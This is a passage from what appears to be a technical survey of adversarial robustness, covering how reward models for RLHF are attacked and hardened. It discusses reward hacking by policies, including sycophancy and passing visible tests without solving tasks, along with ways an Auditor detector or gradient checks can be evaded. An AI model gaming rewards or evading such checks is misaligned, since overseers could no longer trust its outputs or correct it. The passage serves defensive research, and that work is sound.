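Their remedy keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. This discourages sudden jumps in confidence on images that the network has long had difficulty classifying. The best accuracy on attacked test images rose to 55.8%, and accuracy fell only about one point from its peak by the end of training, compared with almost eight points under plain PGD training.

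In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) measured the share of passes in which the network classified each training image correctly under attack. When they removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest shares, robust overfitting under PGD training disappeared. Removing the same number at random did not help. Many of the low-share images looked ambiguous to people, but few were mislabelled.

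Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, also removed images, but chose them by the network's current loss on them, and their results suggest the opposite. Removing images with a large loss just before overfitting normally begins made little difference, but ignoring images whenever their loss was small eliminated the overfitting. They argue that a fixed attack becomes too weak as the network grows more robust, and that further training on the resulting easy examples causes the overfitting. Most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small only after the first learning-rate cut.

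These results are less contradictory than they look. Once the network has memorised an image that it got wrong for 100 passes, the image has a small loss, and the rule of ignoring small losses stops the network from fitting it further. But if memorised hard images were the whole cause, removing those with large losses beforehand should also have helped, so the cause remains unsettled. The successful remedies all keep the network from fitting some training examples as closely as it could.

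Reward models could have the same problem because the Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero. A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points has a loss of 0.05, and one that it ranks correctly by six points still has a loss of 0.002, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. A pair containing an exploit that the developer has labelled as bad may soon become this easy for the model to rank. A developer could follow Yu and colleagues and ignore such a pair once its loss falls below a threshold.

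Discarding hard preference pairs would be riskier. Dong, Liu and Shang found that ordinary training, without attacks, gave higher accuracy on the unstable half of the images than on the stable half. A reward model has to rank normal responses as well as resist exploits, and it may need the hard pairs to rank those responses well.

### Why robustness takes more data

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect problems with small datasets. Yu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a network needs significantly more examples to be accurate on new attacked inputs than on new ordinary ones. Dong, Liu and Shang add that the number required depends heavily on the data distribution.

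A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.2 times the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. An attacker may then shift every number in a test input by 0.1.

| Training examples | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
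|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight is 0.2 plus noise five times that size. The noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can align every shift in the input with the noise. More examples average the noise away, but a developer who measured only ordinary accuracy would have seen no reason to collect more than one.

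Extra data was also the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments. They added 500,000 unlabelled images and let an ordinary classifier label them. They still had to choose a good checkpoint, because robustness varied widely from one training pass to the next, but the error at that checkpoint was 40.2%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping alone. However, the added data must resemble the task. Dong, Liu and Shang cite two studies in which unrelated images reduced robustness.

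### Retraining a reward model on its own exploits

These findings predict that a reward model trained on a few exploits will memorise them, and may become less reliable against others if training goes on too long. The developer should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the model on attacks that are absent from the training data.

A developer testing a reward model would have to hold out whole types of exploit or run a new search for exploits against each checkpoint, because holding out prompts would not be enough. Rice and colleagues could just set aside some images, since PGD computes a new change for each one. Exploits of a reward model tend to come in types, such as repeating the prompt or leaving out punctuation, so a test on new prompts with familiar exploits would measure only whether the model recognises those types.

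The closest test so far is the retraining in Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues kept an adversarial response if it passed the attack's score threshold and the reward models' disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations higher than usual. They paired each one with a normal response that the target reward model rated above average, and labelled the normal response as better without having a human check the label.

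They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the exploits they found and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

With real preference data, policies trained on the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the synthetic experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Retraining therefore seems to delay over-optimisation more than it improves the best policy a developer can get. Two rounds of it also tripled the computation required, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

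The policies in this test were trained only to score well, whereas the attacking policy had been trained to make two reward models disagree. The longer improvement is therefore evidence that training on one kind of attack gave some protection against another.

### Robust overfitting or too little variety

In the synthetic experiment, adding about 1,000 exploit pairs gave the best final policies, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits were not very diverse, so adding too many caused the reward model to overfit. A third round of attack and retraining brought little improvement.

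Robust overfitting in classifiers appeared after about 100 passes through the same images, whereas Bukharin and colleagues trained each reward model for a single pass through its pairs. But if 1,000 responses all contain the same trick, one pass over them may be much like 1,000 passes over one example. Low diversity would then cause the overfitting, and both explanations could be true.

Wrong labels probably aren't the cause. Nobody checked the labels, but in the synthetic experiment the gold reward agreed with the intended ranking for about 99% of the attacks on training prompts.

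Bukharin and colleagues' results for RRM, one of their baselines, suggest that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. RRM adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a random response to another prompt. The researchers tried adding two, three and five times as many comparisons as the original dataset contained, and found RRM a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though training was less stable. A reward model can apparently absorb a lot of extra data if the responses vary. The comparison with Adv-RM is imperfect, because an answer to the wrong question is easier to recognise than a successful exploit.

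The extra exploits may also have weakened what the reward model learned from ordinary preferences. Bukharin and colleagues judged each amount of data by the quality of the final policy, which depends on both how well the reward model ranks normal answers and how well it resists exploits. A reward model could therefore become more robust and still produce a worse policy.

To find out which explanation is right, a developer would have to vary the number of exploit pairs and the number of exploit types separately. At regular checkpoints, they would run a new attack on the reward model and measure its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The explanations predict different results:

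| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | New attacks succeed less often at first and more often later, while the loss on the training exploits keeps falling |
| Low diversity | 5,000 pairs of many types help, and 5,000 pairs of a few types do harm |
| Crowding out | New attacks keep failing, but accuracy on ordinary pairs falls |

The success rate of new attacks during training is the most important of these measurements. If it fell and then rose, and an earlier checkpoint restored the lost robustness, the reward model would be behaving like Rice and colleagues' networks. If training on more varied exploits removed the later rise, the low diversity of the original exploits would be its cause.

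Bukharin and colleagues instead chose their checkpoints by RewardBench score, which measures accuracy on ordinary pairs. The networks that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained became more accurate on ordinary images while they lost robustness, so this rule could select a reward model that has trained for too long. Adv-RM's final score of 84.0, compared with 83.3 for ordinary training, can't show whether that happened. An earlier or later checkpoint might have been harder for policies to exploit.

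### Protection against one attack can leave another open

Training against one attack can even make a network more vulnerable to another. For example, suppose two linear scorers have 1,000 inputs each. One has 1,000 weights of size 0.1, and the other has 10 weights of size 1, with the rest zero. Random noise in the inputs affects their scores equally, because the squares of the weights add up to 10 for both. The table shows how far an attacker can move each score.

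| Scorer | Shift every input by 0.01 | Shift one input by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights of 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 weights of 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Training against small shifts would favour the scorer with 10 large weights, which resists them ten times better but is ten times more vulnerable to a large change in a single input. Editing a few letters throughout a response is a little like making small shifts, while inserting a striking sentence is more like making a large change to a single input.

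Several researchers, including Tramèr and Boneh in 2019, have extended adversarial training to more than one threat model, but this helps only with threat models the developer thought to include.

### Testing transfer between attacks on reward models

Tamber and colleagues measured how far protection carries over from one attack to another. Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters. They trained versions of it against several kinds of change:

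- simple edits, which insert, delete or swap letters and words
- HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose tokens to replace
- PGD on the embeddings
- unrelated sentences inserted into the response
- all four of these together

They also tried paraphrases but left them out of the combined training because they gave little protection.

For simple edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

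w · max( 0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )²

Here y′ is the altered response and w sets the strength of training. If an edit raises a response's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25 · w. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty. The penalty requires no gold reward, only the assumption that a random edit or an irrelevant sentence doesn't make a response better.

The tests used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three rejected ones. All the models ranked the good response first before any attack. For edits and word swaps, the attacker changed a rejected response until it outscored the good one. These attacks included fluent word swaps, in which a language model proposed replacements that fitted the context. For inserted sentences, the attacker added a sentence to the good response and succeeded if its score rose at all. The table shows how often each attack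 succeeded after medium-strength training.

| Trained against | Simple edits | HotFlip | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

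Protection carried over fairly well between similar attacks. Training against HotFlip cut the success of simple edits by almost 20 points, even though simple edits, unlike HotFlip, use no gradients. It hardly changed the success of inserted sentences. PGD, the standard method for images, gave less protection against edits and swaps than training on inserted sentences did.

None of the models had been trained on fluent word swaps, and the combined training reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%. It did make the attack harder, raising the average number of swaps from 49 to 83. This fits the prediction from research on classifiers that a defence protects best against the attacks used to build it.

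The strength of adversarial training may matter as much as the mixture of attacks. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength because it gave the lowest loss on unaltered validation pairs. When they trained more strongly against HotFlip alone, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time, HotFlip 42.0% and fluent swaps 89.7%, all lower than the rates for the medium-strength combined model. The validation loss was 0.179, compared with 0.176 at medium strength and 0.184 without adversarial training. Choosing the strength by validation loss therefore gave up a good deal of robustness to lower that loss by 0.003.

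### How to read the high success rates

The 97% success rate depends on how much searching the attacker can do. At each step the search kept 16 versions of a response and tried 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps, so it could score up to 131,072 texts to attack a single response.

Tamber and colleagues showed the effect of this budget on a search model that scores passages for relevance. With a sixteenth of the budget, strong training against simple edits seemed to cut their success rate from 72% to 9%, which would have made the defence look almost complete. With the full budget, the success rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%.

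A policy gets far fewer attempts at each prompt than the search does. The policies that Tamber and colleagues later trained produced 512 responses per step for roughly 640 steps, or about 328,000 in total. That is enough for only two and a half of these attacks at full length. But a policy can apply what it learns from one prompt to all the others, while the search starts over with each response. The attacks' success rates are therefore more useful for comparing reward models than for predicting how often a policy will find an exploit.

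Some of the fluent swaps may not be exploits, because the search could use any replacement words that fitted the context, and enough swaps can change what a response says. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the rejected response explained how to build a generator of racial slurs, and the good response refused. After 195 swaps in its second half, the rejected response outscored the refusal, but its ending now said that such content was illegal and could not be allowed. The response still began with the instructions, so the new ranking looks wrong, but the ending deserved some credit.

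Without a gold reward, nobody can tell how many of the successful swaps were real errors. This is much less of a problem for simple edits, because scrambling letters rarely improves an answer. The poor result for fluent swaps could be due to weak transfer, a test that counts some improvements as attacks, or both.

### Policies trained on the hardened reward models

A policy in training is a kind of attack that was absent from these reward models' training data, which contained only edited and lengthened versions of existing responses. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters on reward models of the same sizes, using KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. They compared an ordinary reward model with two that had received the combined training, one at medium strength and one at high strength.

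Policies trained on the hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference policy. Their KL divergence per token was lower at medium strength than with the ordinary reward model, and lowest at high strength. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. Policies from the hardened reward models won about 46% of comparisons with policies from the ordinary one, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. Their average advantage on a scale from −2 to 2 was small but statistically significant, at 0.07 with the lower KL coefficient and 0.10 with the higher.

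The high-strength reward model had a slightly worse validation loss (0.158) than the ordinary one (0.157), while the medium-strength model's was 0.154. Yet the high-strength and medium-strength models produced about equally good policies, and both did better than the ordinary model. Tamber and colleagues infer that robustness helps a policy in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. The 0.001 gap between the high-strength and ordinary models is too small to mean much by itself, and the high-strength model was marginally more accurate on two public benchmarks. But if the two models ranked ordinary responses about equally well, something else must explain why one trained better policies, and robustness is the obvious candidate.

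All these comparisons use a single language model as the judge. In the Adv-RM experiments, language models' judgments about which responses were exploits differed widely from people's, and an advantage of 0.07 could easily come from a style that this judge scores more highly. A human evaluation of even a few hundred pairs would make the result much more convincing.

Rice and colleagues' work on TRADES suggests also checking whether the ordinary reward model would have done as well if training had stopped earlier. The results give some reason to doubt that it would. Policies from the ordinary reward model beat the untrained policy by 0.29 at the lower KL coefficient and 0.21 at the higher one. If these policies had already passed their peak, holding them closer to the reference policy should have helped, but it reduced their gain.

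For the same reason, these runs provide little evidence about severe reward hacking. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model were still better than the starting policy, so there was no collapse for the hardened models to prevent. Adv-RM's longer runs are better evidence because they continued until policies trained on an ordinary reward model had begun to decline.

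## Broken defences and the need for adaptive attacks

Developers tested the hardened reward models described so far against attacks they had chosen themselves. Research on image classifiers gives good reason to distrust such tests. Many defences withstood every attack in the paper that introduced them, then failed against adaptive attacks designed specifically for them.

### The record in image classification

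In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their method worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of the methods relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, while keeping changes to the input within the limit each paper set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others.

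The remaining two defences both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the claims made for it.

Developers responded by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. The team selected the thirteen before they knew which they could break, so the result doesn't come from picking easy targets.

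The developers' adaptive tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The attacks that succeeded were usually simpler than those the developers had tried, but no single attack worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and decide what to optimise.

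*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent defences for language models also failed adaptive tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) still describes the robustness of vision models as a largely unsolved problem.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it leaves a model's errors in place but makes gradients useless for finding them. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before processing an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The developer sees the attack fail, even though an almost identical image may fool the classifier.

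Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences did this, and a way around each:

- Some defences used rounding or other steps with no useful gradient. The attackers ran the real defence forwards, but replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a step returns roughly what it receives, the approximation can simply be "no change".
- Some defences altered the input at random, so that each gradient was misleading. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
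- Some defences processed the input through a long loop, in which gradients shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The attackers searched over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop had no effect.

They also listed five signs that a defence is masking gradients. These signs work because a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one only when its search has failed. The right-hand column of the table adapts the signs to reward models.

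| Warning sign for a classifier | Equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | A short training run reaches a higher score than a long one |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | A policy finds high scores where a gradient search with the same freedom doesn't |
| An attacker with no limit on changes still fails sometimes | A policy with no KL penalty scores below responses already known to score well |
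| Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss | Best-of-n finds higher scores than a trained policy does |
| A larger limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate | A smaller KL penalty leads to a lower score |

The last of these has an exact justification. The average reward of π*, the best policy under the KL penalty, changes with 1/β at the rate

d E[r] / d(1/β) = Var(r)

where the variance is taken over the responses of π*. A variance is never negative, so reducing β can't reduce the best policy's average score. A developer who sees the score drop when β is reduced should suspect the optimiser before crediting the defence.

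A policy exploited the Qwen process reward model after a gradient attack had failed. This isn't a clear case of the second sign, because only the gradient attack had to keep a flawed solution.

### Why detection is no easy way out

A developer might try to detect exploits instead of correcting the scores they receive. Tramèr later proved that, for classifiers, detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a detector works against changes of size up to ε, meaning that it accepts all ordinary images and rejects every altered image that the classifier gets wrong. One can then build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2:

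1. Take an image x that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from an ordinary image x₀.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of x for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x₀ is in range.
3. Give x the label that the classifier assigns to the accepted image.

The accepted image is at most ε/2 from x, and x is at most ε/2 from x₀, so the accepted image is at most ε from x₀. The detector works at that distance, so the label must be right. Anyone who claims to detect attacks reliably at distance ε is therefore also claiming to classify robustly at ε/2, which researchers have found very difficult. The search in step 2 could take impossibly long, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector, but it does show that such a detector would contain most of the information needed for a robust classifier.

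A similar argument applies to reward models, and it doesn't require a notion of distance. If a detector flagged every overrated response and nothing else, the developer could trust all the remaining high scores. Such a detector would need a good deal of information about true quality, which is what the reward model failed to learn.

Detection is still more useful in RLHF than in image classification, because false positives do less harm. A self-driving car can't refuse to classify 5% of ordinary road signs, but a developer can give low scores to 5% of good answers because the policy can usually write another good answer that the detector accepts.

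### A policy adapts automatically but searches weakly

A policy trains on the final score, after every ensemble, detector and correction has contributed to it, so it attacks the whole defence without being given a description of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence when evaluating it, which many developers failed to do.

Gradient masking doesn't stop it either. The gradient that policy training uses is

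∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

with ∇ taken over the policy's weights. The reward model contributes only the number r(x, y), and training never differentiates it. If a developer rounds every score to a whole point, a gradient attack on the reward model fails completely, but the policy still learns from the difference between a 3 and a 4. Random noise is also a weak protection. Noise with a standard deviation of one point shrinks to about 0.04 points when averaged over 512 responses.

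Very coarse scores can slow a policy's exploitation of a reward model. With GRPO, for example, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all receive the same rounded score. But coarse scores also prevent the policy from learning to write slightly better answers.

A policy automates the search for errors, but researchers still have to choose its objective. Tramèr and colleagues found that many tests had maximised a loss that wasn't "consistent", meaning that even the input with the highest possible loss might not be a successful attack. Reward has the same fault as an objective for finding errors, because the highest-scoring response might really be excellent. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the choice of objective made a large difference. A policy rewarded for making two reward models disagree found errors on every test prompt, while an ordinary over-trained policy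 found few.

A training run can also miss a flaw by chance. Suppose a reward model has a serious flaw that any one run has a 20% chance of finding. A developer who does a single run will miss it four times out of five. Fourteen independent runs would reduce the chance of missing it to 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The developer may need many more runs if they differ only in their random seed, because such runs start from the same policy and tend to explore the same kinds of response.

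A policy's failure to exploit a defended reward model is therefore only weak evidence that the defence works, whereas a successful exploit proves that the defence is inadequate. Some published defences have much more of this weak evidence than others.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained from different random seeds, whose scores the developer combines. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tried using the lowest score in the group, and also subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

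score = average of rᵢ − λ · variance of rᵢ

Other developers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table shows how these rules treat three responses scored by three reward models.

| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Exploit of one model | 6, 1, −1 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.9 |
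| Exploit of all three | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Both cautious rules reject the exploit that works on only one model. Neither does anything about the exploit that all three models overrate.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in experiments modelled on those of Gao and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found a reduction, but some reward hacking remained because policies learned to exploit patterns that every model in the ensemble overrated. Both groups optimised new policies against the ensemble's combined score, and the ensembles were only partly successful against them.

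Later comparisons are also mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies on an ensemble of three small reward models with a disagreement penalty. The three models' combined size was similar to that of a single larger one. When a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarise text with the ensemble, 6.1% of its summaries scored higher on the gold reward than human-written ones, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. On a test of general instructions with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the ensemble did better, at 38.3% against 26.9%, although its figure comes from a single run.

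A policy could find errors shared by every member of an ensemble even if the members' errors were independent. Suppose each of three reward models overrates a random 10% of responses. All three then overrate 0.1% of responses, so with 512 responses per update, one appears about every two updates. With five models, one appears about every 195 updates, which is well within an ordinary training run. Reward models trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors, so the true rate is probably higher.

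Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding exploits, but that penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise. In their measurements, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward on the attacking policy's responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones.

The −0.70 correlation is also weak evidence about what happens once the penalty is in place. It was measured on responses from a policy rewarded for making the models disagree. A policy trained on a score with a disagreement penalty has the opposite incentive and gains most from errors that the models share. The correlation might be much closer to zero on that policy's responses.

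### An auditor trained against a hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called the Auditor, which estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. Its input is the reward model's internal representation of the response (the list of numbers from which the reward model calculates its score), rather than the response itself.

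In the first stage of training, a policy called the Hacker tries to score highly without being caught. Its reward is

r(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y)

so it loses a lot when the Auditor is confident that a response is an exploit. The Auditor meanwhile learns from the Hacker's responses and from responses that people preferred. Because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, Beigi and colleagues keep mainly those that outscore the preferred response and also differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. They store past exploits that the Auditor still misses, so that it doesn't forget old tricks while it learns new ones.

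In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward r · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on responses that the reward model scored highly, good responses averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score alone barely distinguished them. The Auditor's probabilities averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a typical good response therefore gets a reward of 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, and a typical exploit gets 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. The formula requires positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so users of the method have to rescale them first.

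The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing a programming task's visible tests without solving the task.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Gaming | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 261 |
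| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 40.6% | 219 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Of the six trained policies, the Auditor's had the lowest figure in every column, though all three figures were still slightly above the starting policy's. It was almost as helpful as the policy from plain PPO (78.6 compared with 79.2). The comparison with retraining is especially useful because both methods learned from the same Hacker. Beigi and colleagues argue that the policy eventually finds a way around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response. But the Auditor is frozen too, so a policy could also find a way around it. Its advantage more likely comes from using information in the reward model's representation that is lost in the score.

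Beigi and colleagues understate the pressure on the Auditor when they justify freezing it by saying that an ordinary policy applies milder pressure than the Hacker did. The logarithm of the new policy's reward is log r + γ · log A, which contains the same incentive to evade the Auditor. The second stage is therefore a fairly good adaptive test, and the defence only partly passed it. After training, the policy still gamed 18.4% of programming tasks, almost five times the starting policy's rate.

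The main experiments don't include a new Hacker trained from scratch against the finished Auditor. The original Hacker was trained against an Auditor that kept changing, and a fixed one may be easier to evade. The Auditor missed 5% to 9% of a fixed set of exploits, and a policy that can choose its exploits would concentrate on the kind the Auditor misses.

Protection was also weaker against kinds of exploit the Auditor had not been trained on. Beigi and colleagues measured how often an Auditor rates a random good response above a random exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. Auditors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when trained on gaming and tested on another exploit, or the reverse. Training with an Auditor that had learned only from sycophancy reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training with one that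 had learned from gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

### Editing the reward head

Most reward models compute the score in a final step, the reward head, which multiplies each entry of the internal representation h by its weight in a list w and adds up the results, r = w · h. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits these weights instead of retraining the model.

They first collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers an exploit to a good response. For each type of exploit, they average the difference in h between the exploit and the good response, which gives a direction v. They then subtract the part of w that lies along these directions:

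w_new = w − α · P · w

where P projects onto the space that the directions span. With α = 1, moving a response along v no longer affects its score.

Liu and colleagues tested the edit on eight reward models with their own collection of 1,203 pairs, most of them about law, policy and compliance. In the law, policy and compliance pairs, the exploit is about as long as the good response but contains one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. On the types of exploit they targeted, the edit raised accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two retraining methods. On other types, accuracy changed little, though it fell by up to 1.9 points for three of the eight models.

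Liu and colleagues state in their limitations that they didn't study RLHF or any other optimisation against the edited models. Their test resembles the early tests of image defences, because GPT-5-mini wrote the exploits for the professional topics before the edit existed and so couldn't adapt them to it.

There is a specific reason to want an adaptive test here. Because v lies in the space that P projects onto, the edited score changes along v at a rate of

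w_new · v = (1 − α) · ( w · v )

Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. The original rate w · v is positive, because v comes from pairs in which the exploit scored higher. Since every α is above 1, the edited rate is negative, and the edited model rewards movement in the opposite direction. With α = 2.50, it does so 1.5 times as strongly as the original model rewarded the exploit.

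Fixed pairs can't show whether the edited reward model overcorrects, because none contains a response with the opposite flaw. If the original model overrated answers without caveats, the edited one might overrate answers full of unnecessary caveats. A policy would probably find that quickly, since adding one more caveat is a small change to an ordinary answer.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

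Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, reduce the scores of responses that a policy would pick while continuing to fit the human preferences. Their method, PET, looks for the reward model r that minimises

V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + b · L(r)

V_r is a policy's average score under r, L is the usual loss on the preference data, and b sets the weight of that data. The policy π is best-of-64 sampling with the current reward model. At each step, PET finds the responses that currently score best and lowers their scores relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses. A response keeps a high score only if lowering that score would conflict with the preference data.

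Xu and colleagues then froze the reward model and used PPO to train new policies to summarise posts from an internet forum. All their models had 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
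| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward model didn't. This is a strong result because the attack in the test was much more powerful than the one used in training. The training attack, best-of-64 sampling, has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, while the policy in the test reached 114. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee only for best-of-n sampling, so it couldn't have predicted this result.

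The practical gain is smaller, since the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, compared with 40.8% for the pessimistic method. When the same judge compared policies directly, it preferred the pessimistic method's summaries to those of six alternatives in 50.1% to 72.0% of cases, depending on the alternative. The advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method had a gold score of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

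These tests don't rule out that the search missed exploits. Xu and colleagues report one result for each setting, and the new policy may have stopped at 114 nats because PPO got stuck while exploits remained. Best-of-64 also sampled from the summarisation model used as the reference policy, so PET lowered the scores of exploits that this model tends to write. A policy that started from a different model might find others.

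### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given threat model can succeed. It removes the need to search for attacks, but only within that threat model. The most widely used certification method for large image networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer.

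If there are two possible answers, and the more common one has probability p over the noisy copies, then no change smaller than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, R is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function.

The formula is easiest to derive for a classifier whose two answers are separated by a flat boundary at distance d from the image. A noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/s). If that probability is p, then d = s · Φ⁻¹(p), which is how far an attacker would have to move the image to reach the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same distance is safe for any classifier with the same p.

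| Share of noisy copies with the same answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 s |
| 99% | 2.33 s |
| 99.9% | 3.09 s |

The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of about 3.8 s. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

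To certify a reward model, a developer could add noise to the embeddings of two responses and certify which one scores higher. The certificate would cover small changes to the embeddings, but not the much larger changes a policy makes by writing different tokens. Suppose the embeddings of two different tokens are typically one unit apart. Replacing all 200 tokens of a response then moves it √200, or about 14, units. If 99% of noisy copies agree on which response scores higher, certifying a radius of 14 requires noise with a standard deviation of s ≈ 6 in every coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates per embedding, the noise added to each token is about 390 times as large as the distance between two tokens, which would make the text unreadable to any reward model.

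A larger radius would not solve the problem. The certificate guarantees that the ranking stays the same throughout the ball, but the ranking should change if the policy makes a response worse by rewriting it. Smoothing guarantees consistent scores, but a reward model can still consistently overrate a response.

### Certifying the direction of an update

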